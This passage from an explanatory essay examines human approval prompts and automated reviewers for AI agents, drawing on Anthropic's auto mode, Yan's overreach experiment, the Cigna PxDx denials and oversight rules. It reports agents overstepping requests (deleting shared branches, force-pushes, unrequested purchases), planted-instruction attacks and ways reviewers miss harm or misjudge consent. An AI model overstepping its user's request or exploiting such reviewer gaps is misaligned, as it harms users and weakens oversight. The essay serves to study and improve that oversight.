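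The first group chose whether to allow or deny each action. For the second group, a model had judged the actions in advance. It let 8 run automatically and passed 10 to the person, including all 7 overreach actions. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

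| | Per-action approval | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model-review group is the cleaner test of the argument for fewer prompts. The model removed nearly half of the prompts, none of which concerned overreach, so the share that did rose from 39% to 70%. Participants also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds under per-action approval, though this may be because the model removed the easiest prompts.

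This group blocked slightly less overreach, although the argument implies it should have blocked more. The difference could be due to chance, but given the size of the groups, an improvement of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely. Model review saved people some work without clearly making their decisions better or worse.

However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire a reviewer. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still have been perfect after all 18. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that trimming a short list of prompts improves decisions, but it is much less informative about a programmer who faces hundreds.

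### Rules that postponed the decision

Participants who wrote their own rules mostly chose not to decide in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

There were 245 overreach actions across the group, 7 for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. So participants explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

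Choosing "ask" was understandable. Three of the categories contained both required and overreach actions, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the group. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no required actions. Participants couldn't know that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category.

It is harder to explain why this group approved two thirds of the overreach it saw. People who strongly objected to a category could set it to "never", which left the more permissive participants to answer the prompts. This can't explain why the group blocked less overall, though, because the 39.6% includes actions blocked by "never" rules. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons, and people in all three groups reported feeling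 similarly in control.

Before the day began, participants had answered questions about actions similar to those in the prompts. When an action they had said should "never" happen came up as a prompt, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds, or found it harder to refuse a specific request than to reject the general idea.

These results have two limitations. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited more people for the own-rules group only. Among the 94 participants recruited earlier, the own-rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), so the later recruits don't explain the difference. The gap between own rules and model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

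The other limit is that some people may have wanted the extra actions. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant would have liked it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people in the own-rules group who saw that prompt. Excluding that action, the per-action group blocked 68% of overreach and the model-review group 60%. Some people may also have deliberately approved the lounge pass, a choice made easier because the money wasn't real.

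### Narrower rules

Yan's categories were so broad that one rule covered both a requested airport ride and an unwanted lounge pass. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower categories. In the paper's example, an agent asks to search a company's files for pricing data. If the user chooses to always allow the search tool, the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without asking.

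ConLeash describes each request by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does to it. The user can then allow searches within one folder. Later requests run without a prompt only if they stay within limits the user has approved.

On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless requests run and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such requests. The 16 participants in a user study granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions were narrow, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash to the ordinary prompts.

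These figures measure whether the system detects that a request exceeds a limit. It often then asks the user, who may approve the request anyway, as Yan's participants often did. ConLeash also supports absolute prohibitions that the user can't override at a prompt, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients.

Even a narrow rule sets what an agent may do in general, but whether an action is overreach depends on the current request. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than they had been asked. For the branch cleanup, a sensible rule might let the agent delete local branches but require it to ask before deleting shared ones. That would remove the routine prompts, but the programmer would still have to decide about the shared branches.

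### Why Yan's participants caught more than Anthropic's testers

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's coding testers refused 13.6% of planted commands. Several features of Yan's experiment made the bad actions easier to catch, even though overreach is usually harder to recognize than a plainly dangerous command.

Overreach was common, making up 7 of the 18 actions, while each coding tester saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. People lean toward approval when bad cases are rare, and that alone could produce a gap this large. The per-action group refused about 6% of required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. A reviewer with the same d′ who refused only 2 in 1,000 good actions would catch about 13.6% of bad ones. We can't check whether this explains the gap without knowing how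 often the testers refused good commands.

Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". A coding prompt usually shows a raw command, which even a programmer may misread.

The session had only eighteen prompts, which left little time for habituation. This probably explains little of the gap, though, because Anthropic's testers did poorly from the start.

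**Yan's participants only had to supervise.** Their instructions described the job as making decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers also had coding work.

Yan's participants also had hints that Anthropic's testers did not. They had already answered questions about whether an assistant should buy add-ons or read private messages without being told to, which is close to the overreach they later had to judge.

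Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. For a programmer who answers prompts while doing other work, 13.6% is probably the better guide. People may be able to reach 59.6% when prompts are readable, problems are frequent and they have nothing else to attend to, but even then they let two fifths of the overreach through.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

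If fewer prompts don't make people's decisions better, the case for an automated reviewer depends on how good its own decisions are. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The first covers reading, searching and anything the user's narrow rules allow, and these actions run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also run immediately because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

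The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first stage blocks one, the model looks at it again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. Anthropic tested the system on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases of overreach and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
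|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system more willing to approve, so it misses more. But it also makes the system better at telling overreach from harmless actions. Based on the results for harmless actions and real overreach, d′ is about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for both stages together. Both stages together do slightly better than the careful reviewer in the earlier example, who had a d′ of 3.2.

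The 17% figure comes from a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. That kind may be harder for a model to catch too.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. Removing the results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. But the reviewer may then be unable to check where the agent got information, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

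When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than an interruption for the user.

OpenAI's reviewer performed similarly in its own tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users, who may have been wrong to approve some of those requests.

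### Recognizing danger and recognizing consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting history. The reviewer could also treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

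Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, likewise warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous. The request to clean up old branches leaves the user's intent ambiguous.

Models can do much better when someone has recorded the permission clearly. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested eight automated reviewers on requests where the action stayed the same but the evidence of permission changed. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while it has authority to, but not after someone withdraws that authority. Two reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another allowed every permitted action but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, because it looked for harmful content instead of checking permission.

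Adding a second reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many legitimate requests. In a separate test with 1,215 requests for access to data and other resources, the best model wrongly approved one. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree, it refused that request, but it also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first model had approved. Adding the second model is worthwhile only if one wrong approval does more harm than 171 wrong refusals.

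Like people, automated reviewers can miss harm hidden in the code that a command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, and 14.8% of tasks on one benchmark still ended in harm. The figure was 19.7% with a different agent program and no approval step. These results don't measure the reviewer that Anthropic supplies, but they show that reviewing a command's text achieves little when the harm is in the code it runs.

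Their remedy is to run each command in an isolated copy of the project and show the reviewer what changed. In Claude Code, this reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. It works for the same reason that showing consequences helped people in the invoice experiment. But like YoloFS, it doesn't work for a deletion on a shared server, because the reviewer has to judge the deletion without seeing its effects.

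Planted instructions are a better-understood problem. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 19.0% of these attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with full access, compared with 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks skipped, so nearly all of that protection came from the models rather than the reviewer.

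### What the flagged sessions can show

The flagged sessions described earlier provide evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model score each one from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for instance, scored 7 for severity.

The earlier figures, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, are for unrequested harm of at least that severity. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

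Users chose their own mode, so this isn't a controlled trial. If they keep manual approval for their most sensitive work, manual sessions could contain more harm even if manual approval is safer.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Anthropic reports the share of flagged sessions that contained harm, but not the share of all sessions that were flagged. If the systems flagged 2% of manual sessions and 6% of auto mode sessions, for example, about 13 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 14 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear.

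Some of the 6.3% may also be actions that users knowingly accepted. Under manual approval, a user may have read a prompt, understood it and said yes, but the grading could still count the action as "unrequested" harm because the user hadn't explicitly asked for it.

One bias works against auto mode, because its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted harm per task would avoid most of these biases.

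### When the person should still review

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its current documentation also says auto mode shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Users can follow this advice by writing rules that always trigger an approval prompt before certain commands, since auto mode still shows those prompts.

Although typical testers caught few dangerous commands, the advice makes sense if the person reads the prompt and knows something the automated reviewer doesn't, such as whether a database is still in use or which branches the request was meant to cover. Reserved prompts should also be easier to take seriously than a stream of requests to approve test runs.

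Nobody seems to have measured how many bad actions people catch when they see only these reserved prompts. The closest comparison is Yan's model-review group, which blocked 54% of overreach with little at stake. An employer who follows Anthropic's advice should test the reserved prompts with planted bad actions instead of assuming that people will be careful because the prompts are rare.

### Does complacency move to the reviewer?

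An automated reviewer handles routine approvals for the user, but the user may then stop checking the agent's work altogether. If the reviewer let a bad action through, no prompt would appear, and the user's failure to catch it would be an omission error. The conditions resemble those of the gauge experiment because the automation is steady and the person has other work to do.

Relying on the automated reviewer can still be sensible. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, and if the agent proposed bad actions equally often in both modes, a typical user could let the agent take nearly eight times as many actions in auto mode before as many bad ones got through as with manual approval. For a careful user who catches 80% of bad actions, the limit would be less than twice as many.

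The reviewer also tends to make mistakes in cases where the user's knowledge would have helped most. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and means only local ones could see at once that deleting remote branches was a misreading. But the programmer won't see the proposed deletion if the reviewer has already treated the request as consent. A summary of the agent's actions afterward would help only if the programmer can still restore the branches.

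Users may become careless about the reviewer's warnings too. Suppose 1 action in 2,000 is bad and the reviewer performs as it did in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 4 bad ones and 40 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 11 blocks would be justified, so users who looked into them might start overriding them out of habit.

No published experiment has measured how much less people check once an automated reviewer takes over. Researchers could plant a harmless but clearly unrequested change in some sessions, let it pass the reviewer, and record whether the user notices it before accepting the finished work. Comparing users in auto mode with users who approve each action would show whether having the reviewer makes users less likely to catch such changes themselves.

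## Whether an unread approval still authorizes and still assigns responsibility

When a bad action gets past every reviewer, people want to know who allowed it and who should answer for it. Even an unread approval that had no chance of catching the error can still matter here, because it gave the agent permission, within limits, and put the approver's name in the log. Whether the approver is also responsible depends on what they could understand, whether they could refuse, and how much time they had.

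### What an unread yes permits

Suppose the programmer approves the deletion of twelve shared branches without reading the list, and one of the branches belongs to a colleague. The agent can't tell whether the programmer read the list, and it would be useless if it had to question every approval. Similarly, courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because others have to be able to rely on a signature. The programmer therefore can't fairly complain that the agent acted without permission.

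But the approval covers only what the prompt displayed. In the invoice experiment, a user who saw only a short description and agreed to send `report.csv` to the auditor did not agree to send the raw invoice rows inside it.

The programmer also can't give the agent more authority than they have. If the team lets only a branch's owner delete it, a colleague whose branch the agent deletes can object just as if the programmer had typed the command. The agent may also have reason to doubt that the programmer meant to approve the deletion. If the programmer wrote earlier, "Leave my colleagues' branches alone," and then approves a list that includes one, the approval is probably a mistake, and the agent should point out the conflict before it acts.

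### From "approved" to "responsible"

Approving an action makes a user responsible for a resulting accident only if the user could understand the action, had time to decide, and could refuse without undue burden.

A developer who works alone and clicks through a hundred prompts in a day has time to read them, because each prompt waits for an answer and spending 20 seconds on each would take about 33 minutes in total. Refusing is easy too, though the developer may have to explain what they want instead. Some prompts let the developer understand the action, but others don't. If the prompt named the shared branches, "I had stopped reading" is a weak excuse. If the command was `cargo build` and a malicious package ran its own script, careful reading would not have helped, and approving the command is hardly a reason to blame the developer.

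Habituation complicates this, because people don't choose it and may not notice it. We blame a driver who falls asleep mainly for continuing to drive while tired. Similarly, a developer who knows they stop reading after fifty prompts is responsible if they keep approving anyway, while one who doesn't know this has a better excuse.

The company that makes the agent may not have that excuse. If it knows how few of the planted commands Anthropic's testers refused, it can't treat a user's approval as proof that somebody judged the command safe.

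If an employer demands 2,000 approvals in an eight-hour day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, an employee can read at most 1,440 of them, so at least 560 go unread. Refusing a request may put the employee further behind if each refusal needs a written explanation. They may also know little about the projects that the requests come from. Responsibility for the unread approvals lies mainly with the employer, who chose the quota. But the employee still has some choice about which requests to read, and would have trouble defending a quick yes to "Delete the customer database".

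In both cases, someone other than the reviewer could often have made careful approval possible, for example by designing a clearer prompt or setting a lower quota. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that people overseeing an agent need to know what it can do, see its actions, control its behavior and be able to step in before a small error spreads. It argues that builders and deployers share the responsibility for providing these conditions. An opinion article in FedScoop adds that a reviewer may need institutional support to challenge a system. The employee with the quota would need a manager who accepts refusals.

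### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the nearest human operator, who is blamed when an automated system fails despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

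Newspapers blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that started the trouble, and that workers who cut corners when testing valves had been following instructions. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that focusing on their mistakes left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

A permission prompt can create a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong, because it attaches a person's name to every action they approve. The log doesn't name the designer who decided to show only a raw command or the manager who set the deadline.

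Unlike the plant's operators, the developer at a permission prompt can stop the action with one keystroke before it starts, so some of the blame may be fair. Elish's cases are also a few famous accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often people blame the wrong person.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green made a related argument about regulation in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot do the job these policies give them. He argued that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security, legitimizing faulty or controversial algorithms, and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

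Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Spatola (2026) finds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the assumption Green criticized is still common in US policy, where a human reviewer is fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

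Green's argument is strongest when the law or public opinion would keep a system out of use without a human reviewer, because a rubber stamp then lets a bad system in. The rubber stamp does less harm if people would use the system anyway. Many programmers already run coding agents with permission checks skipped, so they evidently don't need the prompt to find agents acceptable, though it may persuade a cautious employer or customer.

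### Cigna's denials

The American health insurer Cigna is an example of mass sign-off where the law expects a person to decide. Its doctors signed refusals of payment rather than approvals of actions, but like someone approving an AI agent's actions, they had to either accept a system's proposal or look into it.

ProPublica described the system, called PxDx, in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. PxDx checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

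According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

These figures suggest that the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the check against the list, because nobody can study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. They don't show that the denials were wrong, since a claim that fails to match the list may be one the plan doesn't cover. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. This use of signatures is close to what Green feared, because Cigna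 needed a doctor's signature to deny a claim on medical grounds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a joint court filing in a later lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

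Patients filed that lawsuit in July 2023 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) removed three of the six named patients from the claims about PxDx. Cigna had submitted evidence that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that these three patients had no such letter. The patients offered no evidence against this.

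The court also dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients the benefits it had denied them, but it let two other claims proceed, one that Cigna breached its duty to its health plan members and one that it violated California's unfair competition law. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

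At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. By late August 2026, two named patients remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

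Drozd's reasoning depends on the promises in the plans, so it doesn't make every unread click invalid. A software company could face a similar argument if it promised customers that a person would decide on every change to their data, but a developer who approves commands on a private project has made no such promise.

The case also differs from Elish's pattern because, although ProPublica published the names of several doctors, the patients sued the company that had built the system.

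### What a named approver adds

Someone who accepts these criticisms can still argue that a named approver is better than none, because naming someone gives that person a duty of care. A programmer who knows that colleagues will ask about a missing branch has a reason to read the list. But it would be unfair to impose that duty without providing the time and information to fulfill it.

A named approver can also give people a decision to appeal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, in a letter signed by one of its doctors. The letter's vague wording made him suspect that the doctor hadn't looked closely, and he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

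An outside review corrected this mistake, and the patient could have had the same right to one if the refusal had carried no doctor's name. Few patients go that far. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

The best reason for naming an approver may be that it creates a record, which can be used against the company as well as the individual. The court used Cigna's letters to help decide which patients could challenge PxDx, and reporters used Cigna's internal spreadsheet of doctors' names and case counts to show how many denials each doctor had signed.

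A log that records only who approved an agent's actions would mainly help a company blame the user. If the log also recorded the text of each approval prompt, how many prompts came before it and how long the user took to respond, an investigator could better judge whether the user had a fair chance to refuse.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of the conditions that make it fair to hold a reviewer responsible. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,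 and to support them.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or limits how many decisions an overseer must make in a day, so they would help the employee with the quota only indirectly. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

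These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't cover ordinary coding agents, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include software development. The same agent could be covered if a company adapted it to rank job applicants or made it a safety component of an electricity network.

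Article 14 probably wouldn't cover a system like PxDx either. For health insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing, but not a private insurer's decisions on claims. The Act also doesn't cover simple programs that only follow rules written by people, and Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes Cigna's statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

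The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, defines automated decision-making more broadly, to include such programs. This definition is more useful for judging whether a signature shows that someone checked the decision, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds hasn't checked them, whatever kind of software proposed them.

### Graded oversight in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities deals with agents more directly, though it isn't binding. It came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex tasks.

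According to the report, Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. The report also cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may deliberately wear reviewers out, or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A user whom an attacker deliberately exhausted has a better excuse for approving without reading than one who was bored.

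The report recommends that people decide at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, rather than approve everything. Monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight would cover the rest. The report cites Singapore's own framework for agents, which lists high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user as reasons to ask for approval. Deleting shared branches would count as irreversible if nobody had a copy.

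The report also recommends that developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and that the organizations using agents choose when it must do so. But it says methods for attributing responsibility when agents fail are still at an early stage.

Under its proposal for "graduated autonomy", an agent that has performed reliably would need fewer approvals. This works only if the evidence of reliability doesn't come from careless approvals, because otherwise an agent could gain autonomy without anyone having checked its work. An organization would need to inspect the results of past actions and include a few deliberately bad requests to see whether its reviewers refuse them.
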